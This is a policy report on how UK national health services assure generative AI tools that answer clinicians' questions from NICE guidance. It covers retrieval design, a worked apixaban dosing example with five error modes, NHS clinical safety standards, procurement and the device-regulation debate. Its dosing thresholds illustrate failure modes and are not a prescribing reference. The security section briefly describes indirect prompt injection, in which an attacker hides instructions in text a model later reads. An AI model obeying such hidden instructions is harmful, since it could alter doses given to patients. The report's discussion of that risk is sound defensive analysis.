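# Safety and assurance requirements for generative AI that answers clinicians' questions in national health services

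## What these tools do and who oversees them

A clinical information tool is software that uses a generative AI model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidance, the recommendations that a public body issues for a whole health service. A doctor types a question in ordinary English and gets back a few sentences or a short list, usually with links to the guidance behind it. In the United Kingdom, most of that guidance comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which was founded in 1999 and exists partly to make care consistent wherever patients live. Clinicians use its guidelines alongside the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard reference on prescribing.

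These tools appeal to clinicians because they could save time. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built from 300 NICE guidelines, which averaged 9,611 words each. Few doctors can read that much between patients. But the tool's answer can be fluent and wrong, and a clinician in a hurry may act on it. A national health service therefore has to decide what a supplier must show before staff rely on a tool, and which safeguards must stay in place once they do.

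### From guideline to answer

These tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first finds relevant passages, then a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting it piece by piece, writes an answer from them. Lewis and colleagues built their system as a university project, not an NHS product, but they describe each step in enough detail to show where things can go wrong.

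Much of the processing happens before anyone asks a question. On 16 July 2025 the team downloaded all 2,164 documents in NICE's collection and kept the 300 clinical guidelines. Software then divided each guideline into passages at its headings. It split sections longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) at a subheading or paragraph break, repeating 50 tokens on both sides of the cut to keep some context. It merged sections shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages.

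The system then builds two indexes of the passages. The first scores a passage higher when it contains words from the question, and rare words, such as the name of a drug, count for more than common ones. The second uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This lets a question about "blood thinners" match a passage that mentions only "anticoagulants".

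When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too. The software multiplies the question's list by each passage's list, term by term, and adds up the products; a higher total means a closer match. It then merges the rankings from the two indexes. It gives each passage a score of w / (k + rank) for each index, where w is the weight of that index and k is a constant that controls how much the top places count, and adds the two scores. A slower model processes the question together with each leading passage and reorders the passages, and the software keeps the top ten for the next step.

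A close match means only that the passage is on the right topic. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the score with a question about whether a doctor should consider dissolving a clot through a catheter in a patient with a deep vein thrombosis and a month of symptoms. The matching NICE passage scores 0.95, but NICE recommends considering the treatment when symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so this patient falls outside the recommendation. Even after the right passage has been retrieved, the LLM still has to work out that the patient doesn't meet the time limit.

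The LLM receives the question, the ten passages and a page of instructions. In this system, the instructions tell it to use only the passages, keep tables intact, and reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" if the passages do not help. The citations come from a further instruction to copy across any useful links and never invent one. A supplier could instead have ordinary software attach the source of each passage. Either way, the reader can use the link to check the answer, but the linked page can be genuine while the sentence beside it misstates what NICE recommends. Researchers define an answer's faithfulness as the share of its statements that the retrieved passages support. An answer can score highly on this measure even if the system retrieved the wrong passages.

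A general chatbot that answers from its training has no retrieved passages to draw on. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a study of UK doctors' views, explains that developers train these models on very large collections of text and adjust them for particular tasks, and that the models use probabilities to generate each reply. Anything the model learned from NICE is mixed with American guidelines, old textbooks and forum posts, with no date attached. The distinction between the two kinds of product has blurred because many chatbots can now search the web while they answer. Lewis and colleagues tested one whose searches they had restricted to NICE's website.

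A search engine only retrieves documents. The clinician then opens the guideline and reads the recommendation in NICE's own words, along with its exceptions, which takes minutes. Lewis and colleagues describe a design between a search engine and a generative tool. This chatbot, which Ive and others built for University College London Hospitals, finds the relevant text and displays it word for word. It cannot make up a recommendation, but it can still show the wrong one, and its developers tested it on only six short documents.

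### One question and five ways to get it wrong

Suppose a British general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, has a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form and so raises the risk of stroke. Patients with this condition usually take an oral anticoagulant, a tablet that makes blood clot less readily. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose can cause a serious bleed. This patient's kidneys, which clear part of the drug, are not working well. The GP asks the tool what dose of apixaban, a common anticoagulant, to prescribe.

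Give the patient some numbers: a woman of 78 who weighs 52 kg and has a blood creatinine of 120 micromoles per litre. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail.) Under apixaban's long-standing UK product information the normal dose is 5 mg twice a day. It falls to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 133 or more. This patient meets one. But the lower dose also applies to anyone whose creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, lies between 15 and 29 millilitres a minute. The standard formula for a woman is

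(140 − age) × weight × 1.04 ÷ creatinine = (62 × 52 × 1.04) ÷ 120 ≈ 28.

So she should get 2.5 mg twice a day.

The easiest mistake is to use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) instead of creatinine clearance. Laboratories routinely report eGFR, which measures kidney function on the assumption of a standard body size. Her eGFR would be about 37, which is above the threshold. If a GP types "eGFR 37" into the question, or an LLM treats the two measures as interchangeable, the answer will be 5 mg, double the correct dose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medicines and devices, warned prescribers in 2019 to use creatinine clearance for this group of drugs. A good tool would request her weight before answering.

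Other errors come from the documents a tool searches. In 2021, NICE replaced its 2014 guideline on atrial fibrillation, and the newer one recommends apixaban and similar drugs ahead of warfarin, the older anticoagulant. A tool with the old text in its index could recommend warfarin first and cite a real NICE document for it. The copy that Lewis and colleagues took in July 2025 was current that day, but a fixed copy becomes more out of date with each guideline update.

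The tool can also miss the passage that matters. NICE's guideline covers whether to give an anticoagulant and which one, but prescribers look up the dose in the BNF or the product information. Lewis and colleagues left the BNF and NICE's appraisals of individual drugs out of their library. A tool built on that library could therefore retrieve ten sound passages about anticoagulants without the dose the GP wanted. Retrieval sometimes fails even with a complete library. In their tests, the right passage was missing from the top ten for just under 1% of questions.

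The GP also did not mention the patient's other medicines. If she is taking itraconazole capsules for a fungal infection, the level of apixaban in her blood rises, and the product information advises against the combination. That warning is in a different section from the dose. Unless the tool has access to her medical record or prompts the GP for her other medicines, it may answer the question correctly but miss an interaction that makes the answer unsafe for her.

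Finally, the guidance may not cover the case. For example, her kidney function might be falling from day to day during an acute illness. The fixed thresholds are meant for stable kidney function, so they give little help. The tool should make that clear, but the safeguard in its instructions applies only when the passages contain nothing relevant, and ten passages about anticoagulants will always look relevant. An LLM can then easily state a dose without expressing any doubt.

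Only this last error is clearly an AI "hallucination" in the usual sense. In the other cases, the patient could get the wrong drug or dose even if the tool quoted only genuine text.

### Who oversees what

NICE writes the guidance and supplies the text to software developers. Lewis and colleagues obtained their text this way. NICE also assesses technologies for the health service. On its AI page, it reports 17 evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023 and describes a framework in development for using AI to prepare evidence. The page lists no NICE tool that answers clinicians' questions.

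NHS England leads the health service in England, runs its national computer systems and buys software nationally. The MHRA regulates medical devices, including software with a medical purpose. According to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper to a government call for evidence, makers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance with the rules, while independent firms called Approved Bodies assess medium-risk and high-risk devices. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules instead.

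The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects the organisations that provide care in England, including hospitals and GP practices. The General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors for the whole UK, sets the standards they must meet, and can act against those who don't. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which applies as soon as a doctor types a patient's identifiable details into a chatbot. None of these bodies approves a clinical information tool as a whole.

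The list is also about to change. A bill now before Parliament would abolish NHS England, which keeps its powers for now, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheets, *Health Bill* (2026). The bill had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords when the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) appeared in late October, and the Department was still issuing new fact sheets on it as a bill on 16 November. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Health Bill released* put the likely date for the change at no later than April 2027.

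Almost all of NHS England's digital and data functions will pass to the Secretary of State, and the staff and systems will move into the health department. A few of the exceptions matter for oversight. At present, NICE and the Care Quality Commission can require NHS England to set up a national information system. Under the bill, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, they could only request one from the Secretary of State. If NICE wanted national data on how these tools perform in use, it would therefore have to persuade the Secretary of State. The Secretary of State would also not inherit NHS England's duty to report each year on how well it has carried out its data functions, on the reasoning that Parliament can ask questions directly.

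### How far clinicians already use them

Doctors took up general chatbots largely on their own initiative. The best independent figures for the UK come from a 2025 survey of more than 2,100 GPs by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body. According to the College's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, 13% used AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used tools they had found independently, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. In total, 28% used AI at work, and about one GP in seven used a tool their practice had not supplied.

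GPs who use AI mostly use it for paperwork. Eastern Eye's *Three in ten GPs use AI* reported that 57% of these GPs used it for notes and documentation, and 28% for help with difficult decisions about a patient. The second group is roughly 8% of all GPs. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a similar figure from an earlier survey of 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025. In that survey, 25% used generative AI in their clinical work, and about a quarter of those users, or 6% of the whole sample, asked it for treatment options. The respondents were members of a website for doctors, not a random sample, so the agreement between the two surveys is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

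The doctors in that second survey also had little direction. Only 3% said their employer had forbidden the tools, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them, and 95% had received no professional training in their use. Becks Fisher, a GP and director at the Nuffield Trust, told Eastern Eye that some of the regional boards that plan NHS services support AI while others ban it outright.

AI use among hospital doctors is less clear. In June 2025, 37% of the 571 physicians in the Royal College of Physicians' *Snapshot of UK physicians* used AI tools in their practice at least monthly, and 30% never did. In the College's *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI*, 69% of 305 physicians used personal access to AI tools to ask clinical questions. This is a smaller group, and the 69% is not a share of all physicians, but it suggests that doctors with access to these tools commonly use them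 to ask clinical questions.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) helps explain why clinicians put questions to chatbots. It analyses physicians' written comments about their use of unauthorised AI tools, from a survey of 357 doctors in the winter of 2023–24. Some treated the chatbot as a colleague who could give a second opinion, for instance on a rare case. Others wanted knowledge that they found hard to get through official channels. Petersson and Holmén conclude that prohibition alone will not be enough, because the tools meet real needs that hospital systems do not. The study cannot show how common these uses are, but it is relevant to judging a clinical information tool, because in practice clinicians without one may turn to an unapproved chatbot rather than read the guideline carefully.

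All these European figures are at least a year old, and American figures suggest that use can rise quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of 1,692 physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. The highest recent British figure deserves more caution because it comes from a survey commissioned by Heidi, which sells AI transcription to the NHS. Robinson (2026), in *9 in 10 NHS Staff Use AI Amid Rising Admin Burden*, reports that 90% of the 1,000 NHS professionals surveyed used AI in clinical work and that 65% were largely doing so before formal workplace guidance was in place.

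The health service has also begun giving staff a general-purpose AI assistant. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced that 505,000 clinicians and support staff would get Microsoft 365 Copilot, after a trial with more than 30,000 workers. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* reports that the rollout was due to finish by October 2026, and that NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, would typically start with about 2,000 licences each. Use will lag behind licences, since the 12-month plan for bringing staff on board has a target of 200,000 users in the first six months (Potter, 2026, *NHS Deploys Microsoft AI to Cut Administrative Burden*).

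NHS England presents Copilot as administrative support for letters, rotas, minutes and discharge planning, not as a clinical information tool. But a hospital doctor who has it open to draft a letter can type the apixaban question into it as easily as into ChatGPT. Trusts will also be able to build their own agents, which are programs that use the model to carry out tasks. Potter's examples are helpdesk queries and complaints. An agent that answered questions from a trust's prescribing policy would go only a little further, and would be very similar to the tools described here.

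OpenEvidence, a specialist American service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, withdrew from the UK and the EU at the end of April 2026. The company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act among other rules, according to a notice reproduced in a Spanish-language post, *OpenEvidence*. The Act does not bind the UK, but Telecare Aware guesses in *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* that the company expected British regulators to take the same approach.

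Rivals quickly began promoting alternatives. In *Tandem CDS vs OpenEvidence*, the British supplier iatroX advertises a free tool that draws on NICE and Scottish guidelines and on manufacturers' product information. iatroX says it has registered the tool as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, and that its competitor Tandem has put a tool for clinical questions in the higher Class IIa. It also discusses Medwise, Praxis and Umbil as options for UK clinicians. These descriptions come from a supplier and do not include how many doctors use any of the products. They do show that a GP can already put the apixaban question to several specialist tools, and that companies selling broadly similar services have not settled on the same level of regulation.

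### Four views of what is enough

People who accept that clinicians will use these tools disagree about what assurance a health service should demand first. Some think the NHS's existing clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy a product, are enough if applied properly. Others hold that software that tells a GP what dose to give a patient is a medical device, and that its maker should comply with medical device law before anyone relies on it. Advocates of staged authorisation doubt that any check before launch can provide enough assurance, and would let staff use a tool under supervision, within limits that widen as evidence from real use accumulates. Some argue that the bodies that write national guidance for the public should also control the tool that answers from it, instead of leaving each supplier to decide what the guidance means.

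## The view that existing NHS safety standards are enough

Supporters of the existing standards compare a clinical information tool to the BNF. A GP who looks up apixaban in the BNF still decides what to prescribe. Similarly, the tool supplies text, and a clinician who knows the patient and answers to a professional regulator reads it and makes the decision. If the answer is wrong, the clinician has a chance to notice before the patient is harmed.

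The NHS already has rules for such software. It introduced its clinical risk management standards in 2009. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, safety requirements apply to every digital product the NHS uses, including those that are not medical devices.

Another argument for keeping the existing standards is that doctors would go on using unassessed tools while a stricter approval process was designed. About one GP in seven already used an AI tool that the practice had not supplied, and a private ChatGPT account comes with no safety assessment. This is the most persuasive part of the case, but it supports any quick form of approval, not the existing standards in particular. It also assumes that doctors will stop using their own chatbots once they have an approved tool. In the same survey, roughly a quarter of the GPs who used a practice-supplied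 AI tool also used one they had found themselves, although they may have used the two for different tasks.

Ministers act on a version of this view. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether clinicians had enough support for monitoring new AI tools after their introduction. The health minister Merron (2026), in *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government had made no single, central assessment of that support. Merron said that local NHS organisations were responsible for monitoring, within national frameworks, and should train clinicians, give them access to clinical safety expertise, and act when a tool does not perform as intended. Merron added that the government was working towards a more coherent approach. In the meantime, a hospital trust that wants a clinical information tool has to do much of the checking itself, mainly using DCB0160.

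### What the two standards require

Both standards require much the same process, so a product goes through it at least twice. The supplier assesses the product in general under DCB0129, and each trust or practice then assesses it under DCB0160 for use with its own staff, patients and computer systems.

Two public documents show what this involves. In *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust (TEWV), a mental health care provider in the north of England, explains how it follows DCB0160. Harris's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2020) applies the principles of DCB0129 to a specification for connecting triage software to the systems that urgent care staff use. NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, wrote the specification.

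The process starts with scope, and TEWV excludes systems that do not directly affect the care of individual patients. A tool that gives a GP a dose based on a patient's weight does affect that patient's care, although a supplier might argue that it only searches national guidance, like a library catalogue. The consultation paper for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* also lists clinical decision support among the systems covered. Supporters of the existing standards therefore weaken the case for applying them when they insist that the tool is only a reference book.

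The organisation also needs a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician who understands risk management. At TEWV the officer oversees the assessment, approves the documents and advises senior managers on whether to go live, while the managers remain accountable. The trust does not let the officer hold delivery targets that could conflict with this role, since an officer with a launch date to meet would find it harder to recommend a delay.

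The next step is a workshop where clinicians and technical staff identify what could go wrong with the product, what might cause it and how it would affect a patient. One of the hazards in Harris's log is "inappropriate triage". Its possible causes include software that relies on an out-of-date observation, misreads the patient's main complaint, or ignores notes a clinician has typed. A clinical information tool could fail in similar ways.

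The team then gives each hazard a likelihood and a consequence, and a matrix converts the pair into a rating from 1 to 5. Harris used this one:

| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
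| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The terms for severity and likelihood have set meanings. "Major" severity includes the death of one patient, or a permanent, life-changing injury to one patient. The same harm to several patients is "catastrophic". "Medium" likelihood means that the event is possible, "low" that it could happen but in the great majority of cases will not, and "very low" that the chance is negligible or nearly so. A risk rated 1 needs no action, and a risk rated 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. A risk rated 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. The organisation must reduce any risk rated 4 or 5.

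Controls are measures that make a hazard less likely or less harmful. Harris sorted them into design, test and process controls, and recorded who had to carry out each one. A single hazard may require the supplier to change the software and the hospital to adopt a new working practice.

Each organisation sets its own rule for how much residual risk, the risk that remains after controls, it will accept. TEWV accepts low and moderate risks, and accepts significant ones if it can show that it has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. In exceptional cases, it will accept a high or very high risk if the clinical benefits justify it. Harris's key makes no such exception for the top two ratings. Two NHS bodies could therefore follow the same standards and rate a risk the same way, but reach different decisions about whether to proceed.

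The clinical safety case sets out the argument and evidence for release. The Clinical Safety Officer approves it and makes a recommendation to senior managers. In Harris's report, the clinical lead, who was also the Clinical Safety Officer, confirmed that the team had reduced the risk "to an acceptable level". NHS Digital had done no testing by then because it was writing a specification, not building software, and it left testing to suppliers. That was reasonable for a specification, but it means a signed safety case can depend on tests that someone else has yet to run. A trust that receives one needs to see the evidence for it.

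After release, TEWV's officer evaluates incidents and oversees changes to the safety documents when the supplier or the trust alters the product. This continues until the trust stops using the product.

### The apixaban question in a hazard log

Suppose a trust is assessing a tool that might answer the apixaban question for the 78-year-old woman, and wants to record the risk that it doubles her dose by relying on her eGFR. With Harris's matrix, the entry could look like this:

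| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool gives too high a dose of apixaban |
| Cause | It uses eGFR in place of creatinine clearance |
| Possible harm | A serious bleed, which could be fatal |
| Existing controls | A link to the source; the GP reads the answer before prescribing |
| Initial risk | Major consequence, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Design control (supplier) | The tool asks for age, sex, weight and creatinine, and ordinary code, not the LLM, calculates the clearance. It gives no dose if a figure is missing |
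| Test control (supplier) | After every change, the supplier runs questions about patients just above and just below each threshold |
| Process control (trust) | Prescribers confirm the dose in the BNF |
| Residual risk | Major consequence, low likelihood: 3 |

The controls are substantial, but the risk rating is still 3 because the matrix gives a major consequence that rating at both medium and low likelihood. The trust can accept the residual 3 if it can show that further reduction is impractical. Alternatively, it can claim that the likelihood is now very low, which lowers the rating to 2 and makes approval easier. That claim may be justified, but a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to make it without good grounds.

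The likelihood scale also doesn't define the number of questions, patients or years over which to judge a risk. If 250 trusts each put 200 apixaban questions a year to the same tool, and it gave one dangerous answer in every 1,000 even with the controls in place, each trust would expect a dangerous answer about once in five years and could reasonably call that low. Across the country there would be about 50 a year. If several patients died, the consequence would be catastrophic, and even a low likelihood would then produce a risk rating of 4. A hazard that each trust can accept may therefore be unacceptable nationally, but when the judgement is left to local organisations, nobody is responsible for adding up the total. The supplier's own DCB0129 log should cover all its customers, but the supplier has a commercial interest in finding the risk acceptable.

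The meaning of "initial risk" is also unclear. NHS England's hazard log template has headings for both initial clinical risk and existing controls. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, by Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject, reports that people interpret these terms in very different ways. In the apixaban entry, the team might include the GP's check of the answer in the initial score, or it might score the tool as if nobody checked it. If it includes the check in the initial score and then lowers the residual risk because of the same check, it counts the check twice. The form also doesn't provide evidence on whether GPs would notice the error.

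Each row covers one cause, so the superseded guideline, the missing passage and the overlooked itraconazole need separate entries, with different controls and owners. The case that the guidance does not cover is the hardest to write down, because the team has to foresee situations that were not foreseen when the guidance was written.

### How far the law makes them binding

Official descriptions of the standards' legal force differ. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes compliance as "mandatory under the Act", meaning the Health and Social Care Act 2012. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's guide for organisations adopting technology, calls it "legally required". The supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the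 most exact account, stating that NHS England published both standards under section 250 of the 2012 Act and that bodies with health and care functions must "have regard" to them.

Under a duty to have regard to the standard, a trust has to take it into account and should have a good reason for departing from it, but does not break the law merely by falling short of a requirement. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the 2012 Act attached no consequences to non-compliance.

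Parliament has since strengthened section 250 twice. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 replaced the duty to have regard to a standard with a duty to comply with it. Another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows standards to bind IT providers too. Bevan Brittan's *New information standards for health & social care* (2025) describes the definition of those providers as broad, covering both devices and services. But neither change strengthened existing standards. The weaker duty continues for older standards until someone revokes or republishes them under the new powers, according to the trade association BIVDA's *NHS: Legislative changes and mandatory information standards* (2025). DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, so the duty to have regard still applies to them.

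For now, the pressure on suppliers to meet DCB0129 comes mainly from their customers. The AI and Digital Regulations Service advises NHS organisations not to adopt technology that fails the standards, and a contract can make compliance enforceable. If NHS England reissues the standards under the amended Act, trusts will have to comply and suppliers could come under a direct duty. Even then, the power to fine care providers, as Mills & Reeve describe it, does not extend to public bodies, which would include NHS trusts.

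The bigger practical weakness is enforcement. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025, with manufacturers, care providers, Clinical Safety Officers and industry experts. Participants consistently found the current means of securing compliance insufficient, and wanted better tracking, clearer consequences and a closer link to inspection. NHS England points to thousands of trained Clinical Safety Officers as a sign of the system's maturity, but its review gives no figure for how many organisations follow the standards in full. It is hard to defend the view that the standards are enough if applied properly when nobody can say how often they are.

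### The procurement form, patient data and cyber security

Before a trust buys a tool, it normally reviews the supplier's answers to the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a national form that brings together clinical safety, data protection, technical security and other requirements. The law does not require the DTAC, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, but the NHS treats it as the minimum standard for buying.

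The current DTAC form is version 2 (techUK, *Event roundup DTAC reform*). NHS England introduced it on 24 February 2026 and asked buyers and suppliers to retire the old one before 6 April (NHS England, *How DTAC works*). It has 25% fewer questions, mostly because NHS England removed overlaps with other forms. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the supplier's Clinical Safety Officer no longer has to take NHS Digital's training. This opens the role to people who trained elsewhere, but it also removes a simple way to check that they have been trained.

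The DTAC adds little independent evidence about whether a tool's answers are right. It includes the clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, and a buyer who relies on it for clinical safety is mostly relying on the supplier's DCB0129 work. NHS England says in *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* that the DTAC will be updated again once the review of those two standards is complete.

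Patient information is also covered by data protection law, which is separate from the safety standards. UK law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to the people concerned. This written analysis sets out what personal data a system will use, why, on what legal basis, and how its use could harm them. A tool that reads the patient's record processes health data, which has extra legal protection. Whether a typed question contains personal data is less clear. "Woman, 78, 52 kg, creatinine 120" includes no name, but the practice can match it to a patient, so it is safer to treat it as personal data. The assessment should then cover where the question goes, how long the supplier keeps it and whether anyone may use it to train a model.

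Protecting patients' privacy can make the tool's answers less accurate. A practice could reduce the data protection risk by telling staff never to enter patient details, but the GP would then ask about apixaban in general and get an answer that ignores the woman's weight, kidney function and itraconazole. The design control in the hazard log works only if the tool may ask for those details. The clinical safety and data protection assessments therefore have to set the same rules for what a clinician may type, although different people usually write them. TEWV, for example, excludes privacy and security issues from its clinical risk process and sends them to other teams.

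The same split can hide a cyber security problem with clinical effects. In its scribe guidance, NHS England asks organisations and suppliers to meet the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, the health service's self-assessment for data security, and to hold Cyber Essentials certification, a government-backed scheme covering basic protections. NHS England also warns of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will later read. A clinical information tool that searches the web or reads letters in the patient's record gives an attacker many more openings than one that searches only a controlled copy of NICE guidance. Someone who altered the tool's copy of a guideline could also change every dose it gave on that subject without stealing any data, so this risk belongs in the hazard log as well as in the security file.

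### Ambient scribes as a precedent

The NHS has already applied these procedures to generative AI in ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation, transcribe it and use an LLM to draft the notes or a letter. NHS England first issued guidance for adopters in April 2025 and published version 3 of the technical part on 29 July 2026.

It applied existing safety standards to the technology instead of writing a new one. An organisation that wants a scribe must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case, complete its own DCB0160 documents and a data protection impact assessment, train its staff, and have users check every output before acting on it. It must also monitor the product in use by collecting and analysing its own data, not just accepting the manufacturer's. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still meet all the requirements during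 it.

NHS England and the MHRA wrote to trusts and regional boards on the day version 3 appeared. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), confirms that NHS organisations remain responsible for deploying scribes safely. It also asks boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model. The provision for model updates would be just as useful to buyers of clinical information tools, since their suppliers often rent the model from another company.

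National support for these local decisions is limited. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, and it does not endorse the products. Version 3 still describes the example templates for local safety documents as in development. Chueng's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* lists ten steps for a GP practice that wants a scribe, beginning with the appointment of a lead who may need training as a Clinical Safety Officer. A large hospital can spread that work across a digital team, but a practice with four doctors has to find time for it, and a neighbouring practice repeats most of the work for the same product.

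Much of this would transfer easily to clinical information tools, but the most important safeguard, the clinician's review of every output, would not. A doctor who reads a scribe's note has just heard the conversation it describes, and can spot an invented symptom from memory. A doctor who asks a clinical information tool about something they do not know or cannot recall has to open the guideline or the BNF to check the answer, which takes the time the tool was supposed to save. The same instruction to review every output therefore requires much more work from the user of an information tool.

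Scribes and clinical information tools also have different hazards. NHS England's hazard list for scribes includes regional accents, speech disorders and a hypothetical remark recorded as a diagnosis. A list for an information tool needs to include retrieval failures, superseded guidance and misapplied thresholds. NHS England also wants scribe suppliers to install safeguards that keep the product within its intended use and stop users from getting it to suggest a diagnosis, especially if it is not registered as a medical device. Many clinical information tools, however, are mainly intended to advise on diagnosis or treatment. The same July letter confirms that scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment are medical devices. The guidance on scribes, the nearest precedent, therefore only partly supports the view that existing standards are enough.

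### Can the standards cope with changing software?

Critics object that the standards suit software that stays the same between releases. A tester can enter a patient's details into a conventional dose calculator, confirm the result, and expect the same result next month. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, and GPs can phrase the apixaban question in many ways. Within a few weeks, the supplier may change its instructions to the model, the developer may replace the model, and NICE may update the guideline.

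The triage specification shows the slower pace of a conventional safety case. Harris recorded a first draft on 25 November 2019 and an endorsement on 15 January 2020, about seven weeks later. The next version took about five weeks, from a draft on 2 March to endorsement on 8 April. Suppliers had to prove conformance at a single point in time and retest when a new version affected the relevant functions. A supplier that adjusts its tool every week could not go through a five-week approval each time. It would either make changes less often or decide for itself which ones were too small to need approval.

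NHS England accepts much of this criticism. In the supporting information for its review, it acknowledges that AI and similar technologies bring new kinds of risk that the current standards "do not adequately address". It also recognises that developers now release small changes continuously instead of building a system in one long sequence.

Supporters can reply that the standards prescribe a process, not a particular kind of test. The process does not require software to give identical answers, and its risk matrix uses likelihoods. A team can list "the model changes without notice" as a hazard. Its controls might fix the model version in the contract, require the supplier to rerun a set of test questions before any update, and allow the trust to return to the previous version. This approach works well for changes that the supplier knows about and discloses, but less well for the everyday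 variation in an LLM's answers. To cover that variation, the hazard log needs an estimate of how often the tool is dangerously wrong. The standards set neither an acceptable error rate nor a number of test questions, so two suppliers could comply after very different amounts of testing.

The other reply is that the standards are being revised. The focus groups wanted NHS England to modernise the standards rather than retire them, and found no existing alternative that could replace them. They supported lighter requirements for low-risk products and stricter ones for high-risk products, and they identified AI as a serious gap. NHS England then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

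The consultation had 41 questions and no draft of a new standard. NHS England asked whether requirements should vary with a product's risk, whether the standards should allow for continuous development, and whether they should apply to medical devices at all. It also asked about cyber security, about letting people who are not registered professionals become Clinical Safety Officers, and about applying the standards where many organisations use similar technology. It mentioned certification of products or suppliers as one possible form of support. Certification could spare each practice from repeating the same assessment, provided the certifier checked more than whether the paperwork was complete.

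Only one question in the survey was specifically about AI. In the optional part, respondents were asked whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. NHS England said that changes to the standards would probably follow from the earlier part, where respondents could propose AI requirements only in an open text box. If too few did, the most likely result is new guidance on AI alongside largely general requirements.

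NHS England has promised a report on the responses with a proposed approach to revision, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. It says some new guidance and templates may come quickly, while other changes will take longer. If Parliament abolishes NHS England first, the health department will have to complete the revision. Until the standards are revised, the 2018 versions and the weaker duty attached to them remain in force.

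## The view that the tool should be regulated as a medical device

Supporters of device regulation argue that an answer about a particular patient's treatment influences that patient's care however the product is labelled, so someone independent of the supplier should examine the tool and its clinical evidence before staff rely on it. If a tool gives a GP the wrong dose of apixaban for a 78-year-old woman and the GP prescribes it, her risk of a bleed is the same whether the supplier calls the product a reference library or a prescribing aid.

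Health services already accept this reasoning for hardware. A company that makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, cannot sell them until an independent body has checked that the rate is right. Software that recommends twice the correct dose of an anticoagulant can hurt a patient as badly as a pump that runs too fast.

Device law would also make up for some weaknesses in the NHS standards. Its duties fall directly on the supplier, and breaching them can be a criminal offence. One assessment can cover the whole country, so a practice with four doctors would not have to assess an LLM itself. Device law also makes someone responsible for monitoring the total harm. *Information on how AI is used in Health* explains that manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, investigate them, and report significant increases in less serious ones. Fifty dangerous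 answers about apixaban a year, spread over 250 trusts, might look like isolated mistakes to each trust, but the supplier could see a pattern if clinicians reported them.

### Who holds this view

Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical device regulation at Dresden University of Technology, and four co-authors argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that LLM chatbots need approval as medical devices if they are to be used in patient care. They also argued that the chatbots of the time fell short on validation, oversight and transparency. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument for independent approval does not depend on poor performance.

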